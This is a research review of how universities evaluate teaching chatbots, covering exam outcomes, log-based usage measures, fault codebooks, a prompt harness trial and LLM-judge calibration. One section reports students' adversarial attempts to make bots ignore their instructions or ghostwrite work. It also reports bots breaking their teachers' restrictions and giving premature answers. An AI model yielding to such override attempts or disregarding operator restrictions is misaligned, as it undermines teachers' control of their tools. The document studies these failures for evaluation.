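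The researchers and groups of four to six lecturers worked through possible solutions in 90-minute workshops. A chatbot scored 18 out of 20 on criteria such as feasibility and impact, ahead of a mobile app (14) and an improved learning management system (11). The resulting bot, StudyBuddy, drew on course materials, gave step-by-step explanations and set practice questions. Lecturers used it with their students who were preparing for exams.

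Afterwards, the same 20 lecturers were much more positive. Their average rating of their capacity to give personalised feedback rose from 2.15 to 4.10 out of 5. In interviews they reported fewer repeated questions, more efficient teaching and more confident students. These were impressions, however, rather than counts of questions or hours. The exam results were less encouraging:

| Module | Group | Mean mark out of 45 | Standard deviation |
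|---|---|---|---|
| Software Development Practices | With StudyBuddy | 30.98 | 7.27 |
| Software Development Practices | Without, group A | 23.11 | 8.77 |
| Software Development Practices | Without, group B | 30.60 | 6.71 |
| AI Ethics and Bias | With StudyBuddy | 17.04 | 4.70 |
| AI Ethics and Bias | Without | 17.43 | 5.15 |

In the software module, students with StudyBuddy scored about 1 SD higher than group A but only 0.05 SD higher than group B. The researchers had no earlier marks for these students, so nobody can tell which comparison is fairer. In the ethics module, the StudyBuddy group scored about 0.08 SD lower, which was not statistically significant. Yunus and colleagues conclude that exam performance did not significantly improve overall, although a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

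The researchers then looked for an explanation in the chat logs, which held 1,674 student messages in 269 conversations. About 40% of the messages contained phrases such as "give me" or "answer", which they took as signs of dependency. About 7.5% looked like text copied from assignments or exam papers, and only 1.5% asked the bot to verify something. They classed 82% as not clearly connected to the students' modules. In their view, many students left the chatbot to plan and check their learning, a habit that other researchers call "metacognitive laziness".

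Some of these counts are rough. A student who writes "is my answer right?" is not asking for a solution, and a follow-up such as "why?" can't be linked to a module when read alone. The small number of conversations may be more informative. Even if only the 103 students with access in the software module used StudyBuddy, they averaged fewer than three conversations and about 16 messages each. One lecturer said that weaker students "used it nightly", which may be true of a few but cannot be true of most. With so little use, even an excellent tutor might not have changed the average mark.

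Lecturers also thought that stronger students checked the bot's answers while weaker ones relied on them. The researchers could not test this because they worked with anonymised logs and could not match conversations to marks.

Not all of this applies to universities, where students might use the same bot differently. Vocational institutions in Singapore put practical skills ahead of theory, and these lecturers began with little confidence that their students could direct their own learning. In both settings, though, repeated questions are common before exams, and it is hard to infer learning from a teacher's workload. Teachers' praise is also weak evidence that students have learned more. Most instructors were positive in the university trial by Li and colleagues, where exam scores rose, but lecturers were also positive in Singapore, where scores did not measurably improve.

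### Making teacher reports more reliable

Teachers who volunteer to try or discuss a chatbot tend to be enthusiasts. For *Bespoke Bots* (2026), researchers sought out instructors who had already experimented with AI in teaching. This is a sensible way to learn what features such teachers want, but it cannot show what a whole department thinks. Developers have even more reason to be optimistic. In Times Higher Education's *The case for the omnichannel AI assistant* (2026), two staff members at Hong Kong Polytechnic University write that limiting their bot to course materials ensures every response is accurate, but they give no data. Cosaro and Russo, who also helped build the tool they describe, acknowledge that this method does not eliminate invented answers.

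The best remedy is to interview teachers who declined the tool or gave up on it. Li and colleagues interviewed the instructors who had put their designs into use, but another instructor in the trial had tested a bot, found its answers too inaccurate and run out of time to improve it. That experience would be valuable to a university deciding whether to expand a deployment. Staff could pick a few such teachers at random and ask what they tried, what put them off and whether their students use AI anyway. The interviewer should be someone who did not build the tool.

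Teachers can also mistake easier work for saved time, or saved time for learning. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports that teaching assistants who received AI drafts gave more and longer feedback, but found no evidence that they spent less time on it. Some had to proofread and reword the drafts. Surveys should therefore have separate questions about workload and learning, and staff should check claims of saved time against a record of hours kept for at least a week or two. Teachers can also write down how they expect the class to do on an unaided test before they see the marks. If their predictions are often wrong, the department should give their impressions of learning less weight.

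A teacher may base a confident opinion on very few conversations. Few of the instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues mentioned using chat logs. A department can send each teacher ten random conversations a month, with a short form that asks whether each answer was correct, on the syllabus and suitably demanding. Two teachers should read some of the same conversations so the department can see how far their judgements agree. All teachers should fill in the form before they look at any dashboard, because an automated summary could influence what they notice.

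## What conversation logs show about students' use

Conversation logs keep each message as the student sent it, while surveys and teacher reports depend on what people noticed and can remember. Most logs have one row per exchange. *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) covers 3,542 exchanges by 275 students, and each row holds the student's message, the chatbot's reply, the time, and a number in place of the student's name. Some logs also record the course or assignment.

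Researchers can use the number to follow one student through a term and, if the student has consented, to compare conversations with marks. The StudyBuddy team in Singapore had no such link.

### Why message counts say little

The number of messages is the easiest figure to take from a log. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, tested how useful this figure is in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface that ran on GPT-4o-mini and told students to use it however they liked on seven programming assignments. Over two semesters, 203 of the 295 students agreed to share their conversations. The public dataset, StudyChat, holds 16,851 student messages in 2,214 conversations.

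The researchers predicted each student's score on an assignment or exam from the student's earlier scores, then added the number of messages to see if the prediction improved. Earlier scores explained about 17% of the variation between students. The message count added less than two percentage points on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for only one of 18 assessments.

A cybersecurity course at Arizona State University gave a similar result. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* compared students who had at least two conversations with the AI tutor during a module with those who had one or none. The two groups' module grades differed by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.1.

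Part of the trouble is that a count treats all messages alike. Dange and Lopez (2026), in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, used software to group 344 messages from one month of a modern physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington. The largest group, with 130 messages, consisted of greetings, jokes and other social chat. (Its most typical words were "the", "to" and "and", so it probably swept up some physics questions too.)

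The timing of requests is often more useful to know than the total number. The physics bot received 19 requests on its busiest day in early September and 92 on the day of the first exam. A department that knows this can make human help available during exam week and avoid changing the system prompt the night before the exam.

### Six measures from Sydney

Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Sydney tried to measure how students use a chatbot instead of how much. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, they define six scores, each from 0 to 1.

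| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Conversational engagement | More turns, follow-up questions, references to earlier points, and remarks such as "I see" |
| Learning orientation | Questions about how and why, as opposed to requests for answers |
| Scaffolding resistance | Refusing or ignoring hints and guiding questions |
| Assignment dependency | Pasted questions, a run of unrelated problems, mentions of deadlines |
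| Crisis mode | Urgent language, blunter requests and late-night use in the busiest weeks, compared with the same students' quieter weeks |
| Usage concentration | Use packed into a few weeks of the semester |

For learning orientation, an LLM judge labels each student message as exploratory or solution-seeking and states its confidence in the label, from 0 to 1. The score is then:

learning orientation = total confidence for exploratory messages / total confidence for all messages

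One biochemistry student asked how to convert glycerol into glucose, which the judge labelled exploratory with a confidence of 0.66. The student then asked for sample exam questions, labelled solution-seeking with a confidence of 0.86. The score is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.86), or 0.43. The second request lowers the score, although many teachers would be pleased to see a student ask for practice questions.

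For scaffolding resistance, the judge first finds each hint or guiding question from the chatbot. It then decides whether the student took it up, refused it (for example by demanding the answer) or ignored it:

scaffolding resistance = (hints refused + 0.5 × hints ignored) / hints offered

If the chatbot offers ten hints and the student refuses four and ignores two, the score is (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 0.5.

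Kobler and colleagues based the 0.5 and all the other weights on their own teaching experience because they had no data on learning to fit them to. The same student would score 0.6 if an ignored hint had the same weight as a refused one, and 0.4 if it had zero weight. The scores are therefore more useful for tracking a chatbot from month to month than for deciding whether it meets a standard.

### Checking the scores against human readers

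The researchers applied the measures to 500 conversations (12,650 messages), 100 from each of five sources. Four sources were optional tutors at Sydney with instructions to guide students: two for successive halves of a biochemistry course, one that set past exam questions in medical sciences, and one that helped data science students reflect on their progress. The fifth was StudyChat, whose chatbot had no teaching instructions. The sample left out conversations of fewer than four messages, which excluded any with just a single question and answer. In the cybersecurity course, about a quarter of all conversations were of that kind.

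One of the researchers rated 248 of the conversations by hand, and a second rated 100 of those. Their agreement ranged from 0.58 for learning orientation to 0.67 for engagement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. When GPT-5 judged the conversations message by message, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 for learning orientation, 0.67 for scaffolding resistance and 0.59 for engagement. Correlation is an easier test than kappa, because a judge that always scored one point too high could still correlate perfectly, so the similar figures don't show that GPT-5 agreed with the researchers as well as they agreed with each other.

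GPT-5 did clearly worse when it judged each conversation as a whole than when it judged message by message, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.49 on the same three measures. A student may begin with a real question and end by asking for the answer, and a single score for the conversation can hide that change. Judging the 500 conversations message by message cost $83 and took 30 hours, which most departments could manage.

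The measure of assignment dependency did not work. It flagged 72% of conversations with the medical sciences tutor as assignment-related, while human readers flagged 7%. That tutor was meant to set past exam questions, and the language model apparently misclassified practising them as copying homework. Kobler and colleagues warn that such false alarms may make automated detection practically useless for policing academic integrity.

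### Exam weeks, optional tools and satisfaction

The paper reports that 59% of the semester's use of one chatbot, the tutor for the second half of the biochemistry course, fell in a single exam week. In the other optional tools, the busiest week accounted for between 41% and 54% of use. The biochemistry tutor was available for only part of the semester, which raises its figure. Still, use spread evenly over eight weeks would put only 12.5% in each, so students clearly saved these tutors for the exams.

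Kobler and colleagues describe this as crisis management. Students did write much shorter messages in the busiest weeks, but the crisis-mode scores were only 0.13 to 0.20. Students also open their textbooks more before an exam. For a tool that sets past exam questions, heavier use before an exam may be what the teacher wanted.

Use of StudyChat was spread much more evenly than use of the optional tutors, with a concentration score of 0.39 against their average of 0.68. But the judge classed 92% of StudyChat conversations as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% for the tutors. Kobler and colleagues treat StudyChat as a tool integrated into a course and conclude that deployment context is a better predictor of how students use a chatbot than the chatbot's design or students' preferences.

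The data cannot support such a general conclusion. StudyChat was the only integrated tool, and it also differed from the others in country, subject, model and instructions. Seven assignments through the semester would be enough to spread out use, and students are more likely to ask for answers when a chatbot has not been instructed to withhold them. Students in Massachusetts were also free not to use StudyChat, so it was integrated into the assignments but not required. A university could test the idea by making the same tutor optional in some sections of a course and part of the weekly work in others.

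The two biochemistry tutors allow a closer comparison because they served the same students. The first gave answers when pressed, while the second withheld them until students showed some understanding. With the second tutor, average scaffolding resistance rose from 0.16 to 0.33, and conversations grew from 9 messages to 14.5. But the stricter tutor came later in the semester, when students had less time for guiding questions, so it is unclear how much of the resistance was due to strictness.

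The researchers tested whether these measures correlate with satisfaction using RECIPE4U, a collection of conversations from English writing courses at a Korean university in which students rated ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 5. In 100 conversations, none of the four measures tested had a significant correlation with satisfaction. The largest correlation was −0.11, for scaffolding resistance, and the correlation for learning orientation was −0.02. A sample of 100 can miss a true correlation of nearly 0.2, so a weak correlation remains possible. Nobody has yet shown that the measures themselves predict learning, so the result shows only that satisfied students were no more exploratory than dissatisfied ones.

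### Sorting students' questions

Another approach is to sort messages by type of question. *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Imperial College London, classified 6,113 messages under four existing schemes. The schemes had between 5 and 18 categories and came from research on human tutoring, algebra software, a medical course and online forums. 41 engineering students using a chatbot for ungraded practice in fluid mechanics wrote 943 of the messages, and the other 5,170 came from StudyChat, where the work was graded. Eleven language models labelled every message, and three people labelled a tenth of the engineering ones.

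Procedural questions, which ask how to do something, were the most common kind in both groups. Depending on the classification scheme, they were 9 to 23 percentage points more common in the graded work. Grading may not explain this difference, since the two groups also studied different subjects with different chatbots, and the engineering students could look up worked solutions at any time.

The models agreed moderately well, with an average kappa of about 0.57 (in a version for more than two raters). On the questions that people also labelled, kappa was 0.53 among the models and 0.47 among the people. The models' higher agreement does not show that they were more accurate, because they can all make the same mistake. For example, one scheme has an "interface" category for questions about the learning software, and all eleven models put a StudyChat student's question about a programming interface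 there.

The schemes have other limits that better models would not remove:

- Each message gets one label, even if it contains a complaint, a guess and a question.
- The raters saw messages without the conversation around them, so a short one such as "parameter vs variable" could be hard to interpret.
- A category for requests puts a student who wants the steps explained again together with one who writes "can u do it".
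- The oldest scheme counts "how" questions as deep, because a human tutor would usually answer them with reasoning. A student who asks a chatbot how to run a file may only want the command.

Any breakdown of requests, including the one from the University of Maryland's trial of AI tutors, depends on choices like these. A teacher who sees procedural questions increase should read about twenty of them before deciding what the increase means.

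### Conversation style and finished tasks

The cybersecurity study at Arizona State linked what students wrote to whether they finished the task. Students in the course learn by breaking into practice systems, and they complete each of the several hundred challenges by finding a hidden piece of text. The chatbot tutor could see a student's files and recent commands, and was instructed by its system prompt to guide with questions. Over the semester, 309 of the 720 enrolled students took part, sending the tutor 142,526 messages in 25,261 conversations.

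Two researchers developed the categories by labelling 4,000 messages by hand. After GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of 0.82 against the human labels, it labelled the full set. Students asked the tutor to check or fix something in over a third of messages, and asked for the whole solution in only 3.5%. But among conversations with at least four student messages, about 19% contained at least one request for the whole solution. Either figure could serve as the rate of answer extraction, so a department has to decide whether to count messages or conversations before comparing its rate with others.

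The researchers called conversations with up to three student messages "short". They sorted the longer ones with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers the student's likely aim at each point from which kinds of message tend to follow one another, and found two styles.

| Style | Share of conversations | Typical pattern | Challenges completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.7% | One narrow question, such as how to fix an error | 94.6% |
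| Proactive | 22.5% | Specific questions, moving between understanding, writing code and checking it | 90.7% |
| Reactive | 23.8% | General confusion at the start, then repeated pasting of code and errors for the tutor to interpret | 87.5% |

Short conversations probably have the best outcomes because a student with one narrow question is nearly finished, so telling students to write less would not help. The difference between the proactive and reactive styles grew from under 1 percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the most advanced. It was statistically significant when averaged over all nine modules, but not in any single module once the researchers accounted for differences between students.

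Stronger students may ask better questions, so the researchers compared each student's proactive conversations with the same student's reactive ones. Students were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to finish the challenge in their proactive conversations. This comparison controls for differences between students, but not for how well a student already understands each topic. A student who knows a topic will ask sharper questions about it and finish more often. The researchers also acknowledge that finishing a challenge does not show that the student learned anything. Training students to ask more specific questions is inexpensive and sensible, but these results don't show that it would raise completion rates or exam marks.

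### Several papers, one course

StudyChat is public, large and linked to grades, so other researchers have used it heavily. Kobler and colleagues drew some of their data from it, as did Neagu and colleagues. Three further papers rely on it entirely: *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) and *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The last two mainly study the chatbot's replies.

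| Paper | Part of StudyChat used | Result on students' use |
|---|---|---|
| McNichols and colleagues | All 16,851 messages | 48% of messages ask about a concept or the work at hand |
| Rinja and colleagues | 9,709 messages from spring 2025 | 57% of messages delegate a task |
| Neagu and colleagues | 5,170 questions | Procedural questions are the most common |
| Kobler and colleagues | 100 conversations | 92% of conversations seek answers |
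| Lee and colleagues | 14,637 replies and the messages after them | After a full solution, students most often ask for more writing or code |
| Abrar and colleagues | 16,851 replies and any messages after them | Students are least likely to continue productively after a bare answer |

These results describe the same students, although one study suggests that they ask questions and the other that they hand over their work. Much of the difference comes from how the studies label messages. When a student pastes in code without a question, McNichols and colleagues count it as giving context, while Rinja and colleagues count it as delegation.

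The papers all study the same course, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and anything unusual about the course affects all of them. The course was unusual in that the students were in their third or fourth year of university, most of the assignments involved programming, and some parts of the assignments explicitly encouraged students to use the chatbot.

Two papers on the StudyChat data link good questions to good grades, but the evidence is weak. McNichols and colleagues report that students who asked about concepts tended to do better. They used 36 statistical models to test about 700 relationships between scores and the counts of different message types, and 20 were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 35. Rinja and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of the spring class, 27 and 28 students, and found more exploratory questions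 at the top. But the overall difference in the content of the two groups' conversations only just reached significance, and the grades included assignments that students had done with the chatbot's help. The link may well be real, and separate data from the cybersecurity course give it modest support. A second paper on StudyChat adds much less evidence than a study of a second course would.

### What never reaches the log

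A university's logs cover only its own chatbot. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) instead analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, who each received $10 for donating them. The histories ran from December 2022 to January 2024 and averaged 45 sessions per student. Donated histories come from volunteers, though, and still cover only one company's product.

Rules against other tools do not solve the problem. The cybersecurity course prohibited other AI tools, yet in the end-of-semester survey 13 students said they had left the tutor for other sources of help, including other chatbots, and one named a ChatGPT model. In the log, these students look the same as students who no longer need help, because both stop sending messages.

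Logs also leave out what students do between messages. Abrar and colleagues point out that a student who stops writing may have solved the problem some other way, moved to another task or given up. A student who works through an explanation on paper for an hour and one who copies it in ten seconds can leave records that differ only in the time of the next message, and a long gap could also mean that the student took a break. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that students may also write differently when they know researchers will read their messages.

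Finally, conversation logs contain no messages from students who stay away. StudyChat has nothing from the 92 students who did not join the study, and the cybersecurity results cover only those who used the tutor at least once and completed the survey. The Arizona State researchers compared participants' completion rates with those of the whole course and found that the medians differed by at most 4.8 percentage points in any module. Any department can make the same comparison with marks it already holds.

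## What conversation logs show about the chatbot's teaching

Conversation logs contain every reply the chatbot gave, though they leave out students who didn't use it. A university can use the logs to check the chatbot's teaching, including whether it got the facts right and followed the teacher's instructions. Few departments can spare staff to read thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have people judge a small sample and a language model judge the rest.

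### From codebook to failure rate

Analysing the logs starts with a *codebook*, a list of faults with a definition and an example of each. Two people use it to label the same random sample of conversations independently, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree. Low agreement often means that a definition is vague. They then discuss the conversations they labelled differently, agree on a label for each and clarify the definitions.

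Next, the researchers give the codebook to an LLM judge, often with some labelled examples, and compare its labels for other conversations with the consensus labels. This comparison is called *calibration*. If the labels match closely enough, the judge labels the remaining conversations.

Analyzing chatbot logs well depends largely on how the labels are defined. For example, "gives away the answer" should not cover a bot telling a student when an essay is due. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies that label only if the teacher's prompt calls for guided help and the student has not yet attempted the task. The researchers could be this specific because they had each bot's system prompt, which showed what the teacher had asked for.

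The conversations come from Playlab, a non-profit platform where teachers build a chatbot by writing instructions in ordinary language. During an online course on AI in education, 85 educators built 217 bots there. Most bots never got past testing, but 35 reached their intended users, mainly college students, who held 900 conversations with the bots between February 2025 and July 2026.

### What went wrong in 900 conversations

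The EduWild codebook has 29 codes in four groups. Seven are factual, nine concern conversation workflow, six concern how the bot diagnoses what a student knows or needs, and seven are pedagogical. The table shows the most common faults and two others that matter for learning.

| Fault | Group | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | Workflow | The prompt asks for a closing summary and the bot gives none | 53.8% |
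| No introduction | Workflow | The bot opens with a question about the content and never explains what it can do | 33.4% |
| Too much information | Pedagogical | A beginner asks what a variable is and gets 600 words | 27.1% |
| Too many questions at once | Workflow | The bot asks four questions and the student replies "yes" | 21.1% |
| Broke a restriction | Factual | The bot drafts an essay although the prompt forbids it | 16.6% |
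| Wrong content | Factual | The bot gives the derivative of x³ as 3x | 10.1% |
| Premature answer | Pedagogical | The student pastes in a problem and gets the full solution | 8.6% |
| Too much guidance | Pedagogical | The bot gives five hints towards a definition the student could look up | 5.7% |

In 37.1% of conversations, the chatbot gave too much information, asked too many questions or both. Skipped steps were more than five times as common as wrong content, so a department that checks only whether answers are correct would miss most of these faults. Some steps may have been skipped because the student left early, however. In 28% of conversations, the student left after a single exchange, too soon for a closing summary.

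The rates also depend heavily on a few bots. The five busiest account for 56% of the conversations, and half of the 35 bots have fewer than ten conversations each. One physics tutor produced most of the premature answers, roughly 61 of about 77 cases in the whole dataset. It gave them in about 54% of its 113 conversations. Two writing bots account for most of the excessive guidance. A university with many chatbots should therefore report rates for each bot as well as an average.

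To calibrate the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, two of the researchers labelled 45 randomly chosen conversations, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.71. The judge then agreed with their consensus labels at a kappa of 0.85. The higher kappa is unsurprising because a consensus removes each person's individual slips.

Still, 45 conversations are a small sample for testing 29 codes. The kappas pool all the codes, and a fault that occurs in 8.6% of conversations would appear in only about four of the 45. The judge could therefore be poor at spotting premature answers without lowering the kappas much. The researchers also revised the codebook after discussing these same conversations, so the test was not fully independent. Liu and colleagues recommend a check on a separate sample.

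As with students' requests for whole solutions, faults look more common when researchers count conversations instead of messages. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied almost the same set of bots and found that 75% of replies followed the system prompt. This is compatible with faults in over half of conversations, because if each reply has an independent 25% chance of a fault, a conversation with three replies has a 58% chance of containing at least one.

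Error rates can differ between studies even when they are converted to the same unit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor and found factual errors in five, about 0.1%. The EduWild conversations averaged perhaps six chatbot messages each, so wrong content in 10.1% of conversations would mean errors in nearly 2% of messages, more than ten times the British figure. The two studies used different models, subjects and checkers, so the gap does not show that university bots are less accurate in general.

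### Teachers test for cooperative students

Playlab also keeps the conversations in which teachers tried out their own bots. Liu and colleagues compared them with the conversations of end users.

| Measure | Teachers with their own bots | End users |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of conversation | 1.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Median time to reply | 33 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Median words per message | 7 | 9 |
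| Conversations resumed after more than 30 minutes | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Files uploaded | 201 | 143 |

Teachers spent little time on each conversation and rarely came back to one, so they had little chance to see how a bot responds when a student returns to one halfway through an assignment. They uploaded more files than end users did, typically samples of student work or course materials.

The tests differed more in content than in length. For each deployed bot, Xiao and colleagues listed the kinds of requests that end users made and checked whether the bot's teacher had tried them. Teachers had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds but only 6 of the 23 adversarial ones (26%), such as asking for the answer, having the bot ghostwrite an assignment or trying to get it to ignore its instructions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers naturally act like the cooperative student they have in mind when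 they teach.

Premature answers made up 38% of the failures in end users' conversations and 4% of those in teachers' tests. Of these premature answers, 92% came from bots that teachers had already instructed, in the prompt, not to give direct answers. End users tried to get answers out of eight bots, but teachers had tested for this on only two of them.

Among the 36 deployed bots in this version of the data, those tested more did not tend to fail less often (the correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05). With so few bots, a modest benefit from testing could easily go unnoticed, and teachers may have tested more when a bot was difficult to get right, which would also hide a benefit. Only 14% of all the bots showed signs of repeated testing and revision, but this figure is uncertain because Playlab keeps no history of prompt changes.

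Xiao and colleagues recommend running one test conversation for each type of misuse that students have attempted. This would take a teacher perhaps half an hour. It would help to make at least one of these conversations long, and to ask for the answer again after the bot refuses.

### Repairing the six most common faults

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the six faults that appeared in more than 10% of conversations. They left each teacher's prompt unchanged and put extra software and instructions around it, which they call a *harness*. The harness does three things:

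- It has the bot introduce itself and explain what it can help with before the student writes anything.
- It uses a language model to extract from the teacher's prompt what the student is supposed to do, and reminds the bot of this list at every turn.
- It adds a short instruction for each of the six faults. One limits the bot to a single question or task per reply, and another suggests about 180 to 300 words when a student asks about something broad.

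The researchers recruited 200 American college students through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They randomly assigned half to the original versions of the ten busiest bots and half to the same bots with the harness. The same GPT-5.6-Sol judge labelled all 200 conversations.

| Fault | Original bots | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |
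| Too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Too many questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a restriction | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Wrong content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| **Average number of these six per conversation** | **1.406** | **0.489** |
| Premature answer (not a target) | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Too much guidance (not a target) | 17.5% | 0.8% |

The average number of target faults fell by 65%, too much to be due to chance. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from the two kinds of overload, which are probably the easiest faults to fix because a bot can follow an instruction to write less and ask one thing at a time. Skipped steps, the most common fault in real use, fell by only about a quarter.

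Premature answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, which could easily be chance with 100 conversations in each group. A real increase is plausible, though, because a bot that asks fewer questions and gives fewer hints may reach the answer sooner. This fault deserves more weight than a missing introduction because it resembles the unrestricted help that left the high school students in the study by Bastani and colleagues worse off when they worked alone. The average counts every fault equally, so it would not show whether a repair had replaced several minor faults with a serious one.

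There are two larger reasons for caution. First, the participants were playing a role. Each read a short course description, chatted as a student in that course for at least three minutes and received $3, with a possible bonus for deeper engagement. Real students with an assignment due have more reason to press for the answer, so they might get premature answers more often from either version. Second, the original bots' fault rates in the trial differed from those in real use. For example, a missing introduction affected 6.9% of trial conversations and 33.4% of real ones.

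The other reason is that Liu and colleagues wrote the harness instructions to prevent the same faults that the judge is meant to detect, and nobody compared the judge's labels with human ones on conversations from the trial. Shorter, tidier replies may contain fewer faults, or the judge may detect fewer of the faults they contain. Two people could largely settle this by labelling perhaps 50 conversations from each group without knowing which version produced them. The trial also did not measure learning, so a department that adopts such a harness would still need an unaided test.

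### How much of the work the chatbot does

The EduWild codes compare a bot's behavior with its own teacher's instructions. Researchers can also measure how much help each reply gives, regardless of those instructions. Lee and colleagues at KAIST developed a five-level scale for this and applied it to 14,637 replies from StudyChat, the Massachusetts dataset whose chatbot had no teaching instructions.

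| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Offers no real help with the task, for example by refusing | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to think or try first | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or to where an error is | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use directly | 55.2% |

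More than 95% of replies gave explanations or solutions, and almost none gave hints. This is a useful baseline for how a general assistant responds without instructions to teach.

The amount of help students received from the chatbot had little connection with their exam scores. Lee and colleagues predicted scores on three exams, taken without AI, from students' earlier results and the kinds of message they had sent. These accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help each student had received raised that figure by only one or two percentage points. None of these increases was statistically significant, and on the third exam more help was associated with slightly lower rather than higher scores.

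The level of help may still matter. Nearly every student received a mixture of explanations and solutions, so the data contain almost no one who learned mainly from hints. Struggling students may also ask for more complete help, which would hide a benefit of that help or exaggerate a harm. A randomised comparison between a bot that gives hints and one that gives full solutions would be much more informative.

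Instructing a chatbot to scaffold seems to make it scaffold more. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score chatbots' replies for scaffolding on a scale from 1 to 5. Two university bots with such instructions averaged 2.86 and 2.43, both below the midpoint of the scale. StudyChat and a mathematics bot, which had no such instructions, averaged 1.67 and 1.41. The bots also served different students and subjects, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

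The researchers also scored how far students followed the chatbot's guidance, from −1 (the student ignores it and sets the direction) to +1 (the student follows it). Students using the two scaffolding bots averaged 0.30 and 0.36. Averages were between 0.59 and 0.80 in four collections of tutoring dialogues, many with simulated students, that developers use to test AI tutors. A tutor that does well in such tests may therefore meet much more resistance in a course. Two people agreed with 79% of the judge's scores for students' behaviour, but they could see those scores, which tends to raise agreement.

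Neagu and colleagues point out that it is not always bad for a student to ignore guidance. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what to ask next. The log usually doesn't show whether the student had a good reason.

A student's response to a reply is also an imperfect measure of the reply's quality. In StudyChat, Abrar and colleagues found that students continued productively after 82.4% of replies that checked their work and 62.7% of direct answers. But replies that diagnosed a bug were the most likely to leave the problem unresolved (11.6%), probably because bugs are hard to fix, not because diagnosis is bad teaching. The type of reply made only a small difference overall, and the figures leave out students who stopped writing.

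### Models that agree can share a mistake

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky for a department to save time on human labelling by having several models label the same conversations and trusting the labels on which they agree. The study used transcripts of school mathematics lessons with human tutors. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified why a pupil had gone wrong at each of 100 moments, with reasons such as a misunderstood concept or a slip in the working. They could also answer that the transcript did not contain enough evidence.

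| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Each model with the human consensus | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Majority vote of the models with the human consensus | 0.57 |
| Two people, before discussion | 0.59 |

The models agreed with one another partly because they made the same mistakes, and a majority vote cannot remove an error that most of them share. When they were wrong, their most common diagnosis was a misunderstood concept. They also withheld a diagnosis in only 9% to 10% of cases, compared with 21% for the human consensus.

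This study concerns school pupils and human tutors, and the models were diagnosing pupils rather than assessing a chatbot. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two people disagreed on 29 of the 100 cases before discussing them. The warning probably applies most to the EduWild codes that require guessing what is in a student's mind, such as whether the bot misjudged the student's level. Judging whether a bot asked four questions in one message takes less interpretation.

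*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay marking, found that averaging a model's repeated scores made them more consistent but no closer to human marks. A department still needs some human labels, and more than a handful. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) gives an example with ten transcripts in which changing a single label could move kappa from 0.38 to 0.74.

### Correcting the judge's count

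Kappa shows how well a judge agrees with people, but not whether it reports too many faults or too few. That takes two other figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly faulty conversations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound conversations that it correctly leaves alone. With both, a department can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

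true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

The correction is so large because the judge wrongly flags many sound conversations. Among 1,000 conversations, 40 are faulty, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 960 sound ones, which adds 48. Of the 80 flags, 60% are therefore false alarms, so a member of staff should read a flagged conversation before anyone acts on it.

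The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the calibration. If the 95% comes from labelling 100 sound conversations, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. The formula gives a true rate of zero if specificity is 92%, but nearly 8% if it is 98%. Small errors in specificity matter most when faults are rare, so most of the human labelling should go into sound conversations. A random sample will consist mainly of these, but staff may have to search for enough faulty ones to estimate sensitivity.

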